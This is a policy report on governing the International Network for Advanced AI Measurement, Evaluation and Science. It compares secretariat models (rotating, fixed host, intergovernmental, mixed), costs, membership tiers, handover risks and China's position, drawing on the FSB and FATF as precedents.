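# How to Organise an International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Secretariats, Working Groups, Joint Testing and Information Exchange

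## The existing Network and the choices it faces

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of ten public bodies that study and test advanced AI systems. Its members come from the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, the United States, Canada and Kenya. The group began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is not based on a treaty, and at its founding it had no secretariat, meaning no staff of its own to prepare meetings, keep records and follow up decisions. Members' official names vary, so this report calls each of them an "institute", including the European Commission's AI Office, and calls the group "the Network".

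A network is useful because a developer can release one model to much of the world at once. If ten institutes each test that model separately, with different settings, they may produce results that nobody can compare. They could instead divide the work and rely on each other, but somebody would have to organise this.

### What an institute does

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) gives a good early description of the institutes, mainly the British, American and Japanese ones. All three were technical bodies inside government with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, and they left the rest of AI policy to other agencies. None had regulatory powers.

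Evaluations are central to the institutes' work. An evaluation tests what an AI model or system can do or tends to do, for instance whether it can help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The institutes also do research, write guidelines and protocols for industry, and connect governments, companies and scientists.

An institute without regulatory powers cannot delay a release or order a developer to hand over a model, so it has to ask for access. It most wants pre-deployment access, which lets it test a model before the public gets it.

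The EU's AI Office does much of the same work as the other members: it has a unit for AI safety, evaluates general-purpose models and represents the EU in the Network. But it is also a regulator, with a remit that Araujo and colleagues describe as the whole AI market of the European Union. Most institutes only test and advise, whereas the AI Office can take regulatory action on a finding that another member shares in confidence. A developer who supplied the underlying data may object to that.

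Members also differ greatly in size. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues put the British institute's funding at around £100 million until 2030, with dozens of researchers, and the American institute's at $10 million for 2024/2025, with about a dozen staff. They also recorded two criticisms that apply to any network of such institutes: that institutes may duplicate the work of existing standards bodies, and that their closeness to industry, though it has been useful, might compromise their impartiality.

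### From Seoul to San Francisco

At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). They said they might share information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks, monitor harms and safety incidents, build evaluations and data sets jointly, and set up shared technical resources.

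Six months later the members met in San Francisco to launch the Network. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but did not become members in their own right, whereas France is a member separately from the EU, which is also a member. Kenya joined although it had not signed in Seoul.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priority areas in its mission statement of 21 November. Under *research*, members plan to work with the scientific community to study the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, and to share the most relevant results. Under *testing*, they plan to work towards common best practices, which "may include" joint testing exercises and sharing results from domestic evaluations. *Guidance* means shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret a test. *Inclusion* means giving countries in all regions, at every level of development, information and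 tools they can use.

The statement's wording is very soft. Each of the four areas includes an "as appropriate" or a "where appropriate", and the whole list applies only in line with each member's own mandate. The four priorities omit incident monitoring, which the governments had listed in Seoul, and the Seoul signatories' intention to report progress. The statement also sets no decision rule, term for a chair or procedure for admitting members.

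The hosts knew about this. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) houses the American institute, and its *FACT SHEET* on the launch states that the United States would serve as the first chair and that members would discuss "governance, structure, and meeting cadence" at the convening. It also announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content such as deepfakes, which governments and philanthropies pledged separately. The American share went through the US aid agency, the Australian share through Australia's national science agency and the Korean share through the Korean institute's programme. NIST described no common budget for the Network.

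### New names, and a coordinator

Over the following year, several bodies dropped the word "safety" from their names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, as Cronicaweb's *Keir Starmer elige seguridad de inteligencia artificial sobre preocupaciones de seguridad ‘despierta’* reported at the time, though it still goes by AISI. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a pivot away from safety.

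In December 2025, the Network's members met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, and confirmed its present name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the name change as a refocusing on the science of measurement. It also announced that the United Kingdom would become Network Coordinator, a role in which one member leads the joint work using its own staff.

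The December announcement does not say how long the coordinator role lasts. Two months later, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* referred to the institute as coordinator "in 2026", which suggests a one-year term but does not confirm it.

The name change probably reflects what members can agree on. In February 2026, after San Diego, they published a list of eight areas of consensus, all of which concern method. These include stating what an evaluation is for, making it repeatable in principle, checking its quality, reporting its uncertainty and testing in more than one language. One of the questions they left open is whether evaluations should use "risk models" (theories of how the thing measured could lead to real-world harm) at all, which is quite a large question for a group that began as a network of safety institutes.

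The United States, whose CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, ties the Network's purpose more openly to national interests than Britain does. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits CAISI with founding the Network and describes the agency's participation as a way to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. It also says CAISI will continue to advocate for US interests there. Every member presumably advocates for its own interests, but few say so in writing.

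Members planned to meet again at the India AI Impact Summit to compare lessons and agree priorities for the next phase. The next recorded outcome is from their July 2026 meeting in Seoul, held alongside another research conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the same ten members marked the completion of their first best-practice document there and said they would next work on practices for evaluating AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. As of early November 2026, there seems to be no public announcement of a later meeting, an eleventh member or a coordinator for 2027.

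### What others now want from it

Two things happened in the autumn of 2026 that bear on how the Network should be built.

One was a dispute over access between its two largest Western partners. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, reports that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models until US authorities deemed them secure. Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing its Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Washington reversed its position in October after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said one had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". So for a while the Network's coordinator could not see a leading model before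 release because of an instruction from another member's government, and the accounts of how it regained access describe ministers and bilateral talks.

The other was the Paris Declaration of 9 November, published by the Dutch government as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). In it, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, commit to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They recognise that the Network can make evaluation methods and results more comparable, and more accessible to countries in different regions. They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, create a public repository of testing materials, and work on rapid alerts for serious incidents.

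That is much more than the Network does today, and it is unclear how many of its members want to do it. Only four of the ten members' governments signed the declaration: Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom. The United States did not sign, and neither did China, which is not a member of the Network. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the declaration remains open to new endorsements and that nobody has yet explained how the commitments will be enforced.

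In October around 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of security incidents (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026), who runs the Partnership on AI, prefers to strengthen existing institutions. She calls the Network one of the most tangible results of the AI summits and wants to link its institutes with the UN's new Scientific Panel on AI, so that more of the world has a say in what gets measured.

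### Four layers

A network of institutes can combine four elements: central staff, working groups, joint testing and information exchange. Each can be extensive or minimal, and most of the interesting questions concern how they fit together.

Central staff keep the calendar, the documents and a record of members' commitments. They can form a secretariat that serves all members equally or belong to one member, as the Network Coordinator's staff do. A working group is a subset of members that either handles one subject for the long term or delivers one product and then dissolves. In a joint testing exercise, several institutes design, run or score an evaluation together under an agreed protocol. Information exchange covers whatever members tell each other, from a published paper to a confidential warning.

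Suppose the Korean institute finds that a new model drops its safeguards when a user writes in Korean. With information exchange alone, it emails the other nine members, and each interprets the finding on its own. With a working group on multilingual testing, the finding arrives in a format everyone already understands, and somebody in Nairobi or Singapore knows it is their job to read it. If the members also test jointly, they can run the same prompts in Swahili, Malay and French that week and learn whether the problem is specific to Korean or occurs in other languages too. A secretariat finds out who has not replied and records what the others concluded.

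The layers depend on each other to different degrees. Information exchange needs very little, since two people with each other's phone numbers can do it. A joint test needs a channel for sharing the protocol and results, and a small group to run it, whether or not anyone calls it a working group. Central staff are almost useless on their own because they need something to coordinate.

The Network has already combined its layers in different proportions. At its launch in 2024, it had a chair and a first joint test led by experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes. By mid-2026, a different member was coordinating, and the main joint product was written guidance. The tasks in the Paris Declaration would need all four layers at once. Developing common methods requires a working group. Getting comparable results requires institutes to try the same test and see where their results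 differ. A public repository needs someone to maintain it over the long term, and rapid alerts need a channel that people watch.

### Coordination, accountability and speed

Whether a given mixture is good depends on what one wants from it. Three criteria matter most, and each needs a test concrete enough that a network could fail it.

*Coordination* is how far members avoid duplicated work and reach methods and results that fit together. At the launch, NIST promised both harmonised approaches and less duplication of resources. One way to check is to take a model that two institutes have evaluated for the same capability, and ask whether the second institute knew what the first had done before it started, and whether a reader can compare the two results without rerunning either evaluation. Friendly meetings are not evidence of coordination. The first joint exercise suggested that small differences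 in method can change a result, so two institutes may agree on every principle and still produce numbers that do not match.

*Accountability* depends on who can demand an explanation from the network or a member, what records they can check, and what happens if the answer is bad. These questions can be applied to any public promise, such as the members' plan to agree on priorities in India. Readers can find the plan, but it is much harder to say whether anyone could require the Network to publish the priorities or explain why it had none.

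It is easy to underrate how much outside scrutiny depends on published records. NIST set up a domestic consortium on AI safety alongside the American institute in 2024, and it grew to about 280 member organisations. FedScoop found that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so outsiders could not tell what it had been doing, and even critics entitled to ask questions would not have known what to ask.

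*Speed* is the time between a need arising, for example from a new model, finding or incident, and a usable joint output. It can be measured with two dates. Deciding how fast is fast enough is harder, and it helps to know how quickly new models replace old ones.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 topped that index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*, Epoch found that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and mid-2026. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

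The Network looks slow compared with the median of seven weeks between changes of lead. It took six months to get from the Seoul Statement to the launch. After the San Diego meeting, it took about ten weeks to publish a short list of areas where members already agreed, and about thirty weeks to publish the full best-practice document. At the median pace, the lead would change hands four times in those thirty weeks.

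This yardstick has limits. The index measures general capability, and the top model may not be the most dangerous one in biology, for example. The Decoder also points out that the steps between leaders have become smaller, so a result on last month's leader may still be quite informative about this month's. Most importantly, the yardstick suits only some outputs. Advice on how to report uncertainty stays valid when a new model comes out, and thirty weeks may be a reasonable time for ten governments to agree on it. If a joint test of a particular model takes seven weeks to produce a result, there is roughly an even chance that a model that was leading when the test began no longer is. A warning about an incident in progress has to arrive within hours or days.

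## Secretariats, chairs and coordinators

For ten institutes to produce something together in seven weeks, let alone in hours, someone has to press them for replies. Networks give that person or office various titles, which refer to different jobs.

A *governing board* sets priorities, admits members and approves any budget. In many networks it consists of all the members. A *chair*, or president, runs the board's meetings and speaks for the group in public. The chair normally serves a fixed term while keeping a job in a member government. A *secretariat* does the members' administrative work but does not decide for them. A *coordinator* leads the joint work itself.

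The Financial Stability Board (FSB), in which finance ministries, central banks and regulators watch for threats to the world's financial system, keeps most of these jobs apart. It has an unpaid Chair appointed by a plenary of members, a Secretary General and a secretariat of 40 people (FSB, 2025). The Network has never had enough people for that. The United States was its first chair, but *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) reports that the British and American institutes were both doing the secretarial work, with help from other agencies such as the US State Department. The United Kingdom, as Network Coordinator, presumably keeps the records now, since nobody else has that job.

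*Safer together* (2024), which the AI governance non-profit The Future Society wrote just before the Network's launch, lists eleven tasks for a secretariat. Two or three people could probably manage the office work, such as organising meetings, drafting terms of reference and helping working groups run. The secretariat would also need technical staff to align research agendas, coordinate joint research, standardise evaluations, share expertise and connect research with policy.

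The remaining tasks border on politics: securing funds, representing the Network internationally and managing the admission of members. An official managing admissions can send out a form and check that the applicant has completed it, but if the official also judges whether the applicant is good enough, the secretariat is making decisions for its members.

### Three models and a mixture

The Future Society offers three ways to set up a secretariat.

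In the *rotating* model, members take turns leading the network, as in the G7. This spreads the burden and the influence over the agenda, and each host can bring its own speciality. But priorities may shift with every host, and knowledge of earlier work may be lost. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) that a rotating leader can be ineffectual and can favour its own country's interests during its turn.

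Rotation would be especially hard on small institutes. CSIS found in 2024 that the more established institutes had about 20 to 30 staff. A coordinating team of five would take a fifth of the staff of an institute of 25. Kenya's government had not yet said at that point whether it would set up an institute. If ten members each served for a year, each institute would coordinate once a decade, and few of the staff who had done it before would still be there.

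A secretariat fixed in one country can plan further ahead and use the host's existing offices and contacts. The Future Society warns that the host could dominate, or seem to, and that some regions could stay away as a result.

A host's politics can differ from its partners', as a small example from this autumn shows. Norway and Finland led a joint statement calling for measures to control frontier AI models. Australia, Canada, Singapore and the EU supported it, but the United Kingdom was "noticeably absent", according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). The Network's coordinator therefore stood apart from four fellow members on a question close to the Network's own subject. Nothing suggests that this affected the Network's work, but a Canadian official might reasonably wonder whether a British-drafted agenda would give the statement much room. The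 United Kingdom will also hold the G20 presidency next year, with AI high on the agenda, so it has its own reasons for wanting certain results by certain dates.

In The Future Society's remaining model, an *intergovernmental organisation* hosts the secretariat. This could be the UN or the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries). The claimed benefits are credibility, links to countries without an institute, legal immunity and an established way of collecting money. The claimed drawbacks are slow procedures, less attention to the most advanced models, and awkward relations with AI companies, which may be less willing to share models with it.

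Hosting the network's secretariat at the OECD seems workable even though Singapore and Kenya are not OECD members. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, has its secretariat at the OECD in Paris, and Singapore recently held the FATF presidency for two years.

Adan and colleagues prefer a secretariat that mixes permanent and temporary posts. Countries with the most developed institutes, which in 2024 meant the United Kingdom and the United States, would hold the permanent posts. One to three other core members would fill the temporary ones, and the rest of the Network could give input. As more institutes matured, more of the posts could rotate. Adan and colleagues want the secretariat to help members cooperate on technical work without becoming a power centre of its own.

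The British coordinator role is difficult to classify as any one of these. For now, it works like a secretariat fixed in one country. If another member takes over in 2027, the British term will have been the first in a rotating secretariat. Otherwise, Britain may become the permanent host without a formal decision by the Network.

The most committed member has a principled claim to lead. CSIS, in a paper that Microsoft funded, argues that members who contribute more money, time and expertise should have more say, because this encourages everyone to contribute. CSIS hoped the United States would earn the lead that way, but Britain now has the stronger claim on money. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, puts the British institute's annual budget at about £66 million and the American agency's at $10 million. The weakness of the idea is accountability, since nine members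 who get their coordination for free are in a poor position to complain about how the tenth does it.

### Where staff sit, who employs them and who pays

The three models combine decisions about location, employment and funding that can be made separately. Where the staff work determines who they meet and which country's laws apply to them. Their employer gives them instructions and can dismiss or recall them, and their funder can withdraw the money.

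The World Bank shows why it helps to separate these. *Safer together* uses the Bank, which has its headquarters in Washington, as its example of a secretariat fixed in one country. But nearly 190 governments own the Bank, and it hires its own staff and pays them mostly from what it earns on loans and investments. It is an intergovernmental organisation with a permanent headquarters, so it belongs in the same category as the UN and the OECD. The United States has unusual influence over the Bank, but more because it is the largest shareholder and, by convention, picks the president than because it hosts the headquarters.

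A secretariat belongs to one country when its host also employs and pays the staff. The British coordinator role fits that description much better than the World Bank does. So does the G7 presidency, which rotates each year. The G7 has no permanent secretariat, so the host government's own officials do the work.

FATF separates the presidency from the secretariat, while the G7 combines them. The presidency moves between countries. FATF's annual report for 2023–24 covers the second year under T. Raja Kumar of Singapore, and the following year was the first under Elisa de Anda Madrazo of Mexico, according to PwC Plus' *FATF Annual Report 2024-2025*. The secretariat stayed in Paris throughout. Around 2022, it had 71 people, including staff on loan from members, and a budget of €12.9 million, of which €9.35 million went on salaries, according to AML Intelligence's *FATF grows its budget by €1M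 to €12.9M last year*. The current figures are probably higher.

The FSB's secretariat is based in Basel at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. Most of the staff come from FSB members, but the BIS employs them, except for those on loan, who stay employed by their home institutions. According to FSB (2026), the secretariat has up to 40 staff for 70 member institutions in 25 jurisdictions. The FSB's accounts (2026) show that the BIS and members contributed 15.2 million Swiss francs in the year to March 2026. About 91% of that went on staff and 4% on travel.

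| Body | Where the staff sit | Who employs them | Who pays | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 presidency | That year's host country | The host government | The host government | Varies by host |
| Network Coordinator | United Kingdom | UK government | UK government | No figure announced |
| FATF secretariat | Paris, at the OECD | The OECD | FATF members | 71 staff, €12.9 million (around 2022) |
| FSB secretariat | Basel, at the BIS | The BIS, or home institutions for staff on loan | The BIS and FSB members | Up to 40 staff, CHF 15.2 million (year to March 2026) |
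| World Bank | Washington and country offices | The Bank | The Bank, mostly from its own income | More than 10,000 staff |

A secretariat can be based in a country without belonging to its government. The Swiss government, for example, neither employs nor pays the FSB's staff. The drawbacks of an intergovernmental host also look less certain, because FATF and the FSB each get office space and employment contracts from a larger organisation while their own members set their work. The Future Society's worries about slow procedures and diluted priorities apply mainly where the host's other member states help decide what the secretariat works on.

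None of the three models quite covers a cheaper arrangement, in which four or five institutes could each lend one official to a shared office in London, Ottawa or Singapore and keep paying that person's salary. The host would provide desks and a secure computer network, and no new organisation would be needed. But the officials would still have their careers at home, and their governments could recall them.

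The FSB's staff expenses, divided by 40 posts, come to about 345,000 francs per post. The same calculation for FATF gives about €132,000, although that may be misleadingly low if home governments pay some of the people on loan. At the FSB's rate, a secretariat of five would cost around 1.7 million francs a year, or roughly $2 million. Split equally among ten members, that would be $200,000 each, or 2% of the budget Mint reports for the American agency.

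If members paid equal shares, Kenya would pay as much as the United States. Adan and colleagues suggest that a more established Network might set contributions by a formula, such as one based on GDP, and rely on voluntary payments until then. FATF members already pay on a scale that follows the OECD's, which depends largely on the size of their economies.

If the Network's members paid strictly in proportion to GDP, the United States would owe close to half of the total on rough current figures, and Kenya a fraction of one per cent. The formula would also count France twice, on its own and as part of the EU, unless it were adjusted. The United States could shut the office by not paying. The UN limits such dependence by capping any one country's share of its regular budget at 22%. The Network could do the same, and its budget is small enough that the other members could easily cover the difference.

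Adan and colleagues also consider money from companies and philanthropies, mainly for particular projects and with stronger transparency rules. Using company money to pay a secretariat's basic salaries seems a bad idea, because the institutes test those companies' models and critics already say the institutes are too close to industry.

### The argument for permanent staff

The case for a permanent secretariat is that the Network is losing continuity, that central staff would restore it, and that the benefit would be worth the delay and expense.

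*The Network is losing continuity.* In 2024 a few institutes kept the Network running informally, and Adan and colleagues argued that a secretariat would ease their load and carry work over from one meeting to the next. Since then the lead has passed from the United States to the United Kingdom, and the Network still has no published governance rules.

But the Network's work over the past year looks fairly continuous. In February 2026 it published five open questions about evaluations. UK AISI reports that by July members had published papers on three of them: Singapore on testing whole AI systems, Canada on what evaluators should share, and France on what to prioritise when resources are short. The coordinator also kept to its timetable. In April the British government said it would publish best practice on evaluating models at the July meeting, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other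 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), and the document was ready by then.

A defender of the premise could reply that this is one term, under the best-funded institute in the world, with no handover, and that seems right. The premise is more convincing as a claim about risk, because there is good reason to think the Network could lose continuity through lack of staff, but little evidence so far that it has lost much.

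*Central staff would restore it.* FATF offers some support for this. During Singapore's presidency it was preparing its next round of mutual evaluations, in which members assess each other's controls on money laundering. A round takes years and outlasts any president, so somebody has to keep the schedule and the files. But the secretariat can't take all the credit, because members also have strong reasons to take part, since a bad assessment can hurt a country's access to finance.

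The main difficulty with this premise is that governments change their minds, as they did when the Network dropped "safety" from its name. Staff can record a promise made by ten members and ask about it each year, which would make a broken promise more visible, but they cannot make a government keep it.

Much of what institutes learn from working together is technical, such as why two laboratories got different scores on the same test, and the engineers who ran the test are the ones who understand it. Five administrators could keep the protocols, settings and correspondence in order, but they could not replace the knowledge lost when an engineer leaves for a company such as Anthropic.

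*A secretariat is worth the money and staff it requires.* The estimate above suggests that it would need little money, but qualified people are harder to find. CSIS points out that international AI initiatives all draw on the same small group of government experts, so a secretariat that hired five good evaluators would probably take them from the network's own member institutes. This is a reason to staff it mainly with administrators and leave technical leadership to the institutes.

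A secretariat takes time to set up and then adds time to decisions. In IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a former OECD chief of staff argues that governments can act quickly when they want to, citing the International Energy Agency, which they created after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and FATF, which dates from 1989. The FSB is perhaps a more useful precedent because it operated for almost four years without being a legal entity, from April 2009 until it became a legal association in January 2013. The Network would therefore not need to settle its legal status before hiring anyone.

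None of this shows that such bodies decide quickly once they exist. A secretariat that must clear every letter with ten governments will be slower than a British official who can send it without clearance. Members can avoid most of this delay by agreeing in advance what staff may send without approval, such as meeting papers, reminders and requests for a test protocol.

The larger drawback may be political, since a permanent secretariat would make the Network more formal. In 2024 Adan and colleagues described the Network as a gathering of entities rather than an entity itself, and thought more structure would make members feel more responsible for it. But they also warned that formal rules force a decision about who can join and on what terms, which can offend people whom a loose gathering would not.

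The United States is the hardest case. President Trump dismissed the idea of worldwide AI regulation in September as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A five-person office that keeps minutes does not regulate anything, but a more formal office at the UN might appear to. A grander secretariat would be nowhere near worth losing the Network's American member, since most of the leading developers are American.

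Some critics object to central institutions on principle. In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) responds to the proposal from Norway, Finland and others to explore a new international body for frontier AI. He would rather build up expertise in many places and connect it through common standards, as the internet does with separate organisations running its different parts. For example, the Internet Engineering Task Force writes technical standards, while regional registries coordinate IP addresses and other internet number resources.

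Komaitis is right that an international office cannot replace capable institutes, but his examples do not count against a small secretariat. Distributed organisations also need people to do administrative work such as running mailing lists. The regional registries have offices and paid staff, and the Internet Engineering Task Force has a secretariat.

The argument supports a smaller secretariat than its advocates sometimes suggest. A handful of administrators, mostly on loan from several institutes, would be an inexpensive way to guard against a bad handover. The case for a large technical secretariat, or for a treaty to create one, is much weaker, because a large secretariat would duplicate the institutes' own work and make it harder for some governments to stay in the Network.

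### If the host's government changes its policy

The United States, the Network's first chair, went through a change of this kind when a new administration took office two months after the launch. The administration moved the American institute away from safety, and the United States did not take part in the Network's third joint test. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 briefing by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, had warned before the election that the institute's funding depended on yearly decisions in Congress.

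If the members had put a *fixed secretariat in the American institute* at the launch, its staff would have worked for an agency whose instructions have since changed, and the other nine members could have done little except start again elsewhere. Britain has been a steadier host. Its institute has kept its funding through a change of governing party, and the present prime minister, Andy Burnham, presents the country as an "honest broker" on AI. But three years is a short record, and the British government holds all three kinds of control, so it could end the arrangement with one decision.

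If the host of a *rotating secretariat* loses interest, the damage lasts at most one term, and the other members can wait for the next host or bring the handover forward. But unless the rules let members skip a turn, every member eventually hosts, including those whose governments are hostile to the work at the time.

With an *intergovernmental host*, a change of government in the host country matters very little. FATF's staff would keep their OECD contracts whoever governed France. A secretariat can also carry on when relations with a member break down. The FSB notes that Russian authorities have agreed not to take part in its meetings at present, and its office in Basel continues to work. But this kind of host cannot protect the agreement itself. In 2021 the OECD brokered a 15% global minimum tax on companies. The OECD kept its staff and building, but according to a contributor to IPS Journal,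 the effort unravelled after President Trump withdrew the United States on his return to office.

The *mixed model* of Adan and colleagues includes two permanent members, who could cover for each other. But the two members that would have held those posts fell out this autumn over access to models, which would have left the temporary members to keep the work going. A rule that at least one permanent post belongs to a country without leading AI developers would help.

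The coordinator role was not to blame for that dispute, and moving the secretariat would not have prevented it. The British institute said in a letter that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A secretariat in Paris or Tokyo would also have been shut out. NDTV Profit reports that when Britain regained access, Narayan, the AI minister, gave some of the credit to a recent summit with King Charles III. A secretariat could not have arranged that summit.

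The episode is better evidence for separating the job of running the Network from access to models. Members could still have written their best-practice guidance while the coordinator had no access to a model, but they could not have relied on the coordinator to run a joint test of that model before its release.

### If something urgent comes up during a handover

A change of coordinator could leave an institute unsure whom to contact about an urgent finding. For example, the role might be due to pass from London to another capital on 1 January. If the Singaporean institute found on 29 December that a newly released model could do something dangerous that its developer had said it could not, it might not know whom to call to have two other institutes repeat the test that week.

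A *rotating secretariat* is probably least able to deal with an urgent problem during a handover. The outgoing team has started on other work, the incoming one may not yet have everyone's contact details, and each might reasonably assume that the other is dealing with the problem. The two hosts could fix most of this by sharing the job for three months, with a published rota that names one person on duty each day. Longer terms would also help. FATF's two-year presidencies mean half as many handovers as annual ones.

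A *secretariat fixed in one country* has no handover between hosts, so Singapore's institute can keep calling the same number. The secretariat can still fail if only one person knows what to do and that person is on holiday or has just left. This risk is particularly high in small teams, such as a secretariat of five.

An *intergovernmental host* also keeps the same contact number and staff when the chair changes. However, the person who answers may not have permission to read the finding, or may need a senior official's signature to pass it on. Members would have to settle these permissions in advance, because they would not negotiate them well during an urgent case over the holidays. The Financial Stability Board and the Financial Action Task Force show that staff can stay in place while chairs change, but not how fast an AI secretariat would react over a weekend.

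In the *mixed model*, the permanent British or American official answers Singapore's call. That works well if the AI system comes from a French or Chinese company. If it comes from an American one, the US government may want to review the finding before anyone shares it, and the American official works for that government. Singapore would then do better to call the British official, or to have direct numbers for the two institutes it needs.

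Members benefit from having each other's direct numbers under every model. A secretariat is useful in an emergency because it knows who can help and notices when someone has not replied, but it becomes a single point of failure if members can reach each other only through it. The easiest precaution for the present coordinator is to name its successor early and publish the handover date.

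## Membership, decision rules and accountability

The Network still has no published rules on voting or admission. When the United Kingdom's term as coordinator ends, the other nine members will presumably have some say in choosing the next coordinator, but it is unclear how. Ten governments that know each other can manage without such rules for a while, but this will become harder once an eleventh applies or two members disagree about something that matters to both.

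### Three tiers of membership

The announcement of the San Francisco meeting described the ten members as "initial", so the hosts seem to have expected more to join. Two years later there are still ten. Adan and colleagues had suggested admitting more countries and organisations at three levels of membership, much as FATF and the World Trade Organization do.

| Tier | Who qualifies | Rights | Duties |
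|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established institute or an equivalent national body | Vote on decisions, lead working groups, use all shared resources | Take part in everything, help run the network (by hosting meetings, for example), keep strong cybersecurity |
| Associate | Countries whose government work on AI safety is just beginning | Join working groups, use some shared resources, follow decisions without a vote | Contribute to working groups, share relevant information |
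| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities, companies, civil society groups | Join particular working groups or projects, use some resources | Give expert advice, support public engagement |

If the Network had applied the criteria strictly at the start, Kenya and Australia might have dropped to associate level and lost their say in decisions, because CSIS noted in 2024 that neither had clearly stated whether it would set up an institute. That could have embarrassed the Network. A rule that founders keep core status for some years would avoid this.

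CSIS prefers a single class of member and an entry test, in which applicants would show a minimum of expertise and capacity. Countries that fell short could work with the Network through the OECD, the G20 or the Global Partnership on AI. This is simpler than tiered membership, but someone would still have to decide who passes. Members would argue less over factual criteria, such as having a named public body, a few technical staff and a secure way to receive documents, than over the quality of an applicant's research.

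The associate tier's deeper problem is that it serves two conflicting purposes. Adan and colleagues designed it for beginners, but they also recommend it for countries that do serious AI safety work yet are distrusted by core members because of weak cybersecurity or political rivalry. Beginners need more access than their contributions yet justify, because that is how they learn, whereas members want to give distrusted countries less access, however good their researchers are. A network could avoid this conflict by deciding separately whether a member votes and what sensitive material it sees.

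### China

When Adan and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute to invite. They thought the Chinese government might become an associate, or particular Chinese institutions might become observers. One candidate was the Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed research centre that built a widely used evaluation platform. Another was the China Academy for Information and Communications Technology, a think tank inside the industry ministry that also evaluates models. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) names another possible counterpart, the Chinese AI Safety Network.

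The argument for including China is that it develops models close to the frontier, and a dangerous model can do harm far from where it was built. The argument against is that some of what institutes could share would help a rival. For example, a technique for bringing out a model's best performance in a test may also help someone build a more capable system. The British hosts of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park dealt with this by inviting Chinese officials to only some of the meetings.

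In July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO is broader than the Network and much less defined. Africtelegraph's *Le Cameroun rejoint la WAICO, nouvelle organisation mondiale de l'IA* (2026) reports that WAICO's budget and decision-making bodies were still unsettled at the signing.

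Kenya, a member of the Network, may belong to both. AI Central's *China Plants The Flag*, a newsletter article, lists Kenya among the signatories. However, KBC, Kenya's national broadcaster, names six signatories, not including Kenya, so the claim needs confirmation.

Meanwhile, the United States and China have begun to talk about AI directly. They held a first dialogue in September as part of their trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Days later they agreed on a further round and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026), a subject very close to the Network's own.

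It is too early to say what the talks will produce. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the Chinese side reported a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but neither government announced a major breakthrough. It also notes that Washington had tightened its technology controls only days before. The most specific result so far comes from Bessent, who said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

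An associate seat probably appeals less to China than it did in 2024. China now leads its own organisation and has a direct channel to the US government, so it has little reason to become a non-voting member of a body that its rival helped to found. The United States would probably object anyway, since countering authoritarian influence is one of its stated reasons for taking part in the Network. However, American officials can no longer easily argue that testing methods are too sensitive to discuss with any Chinese expert.

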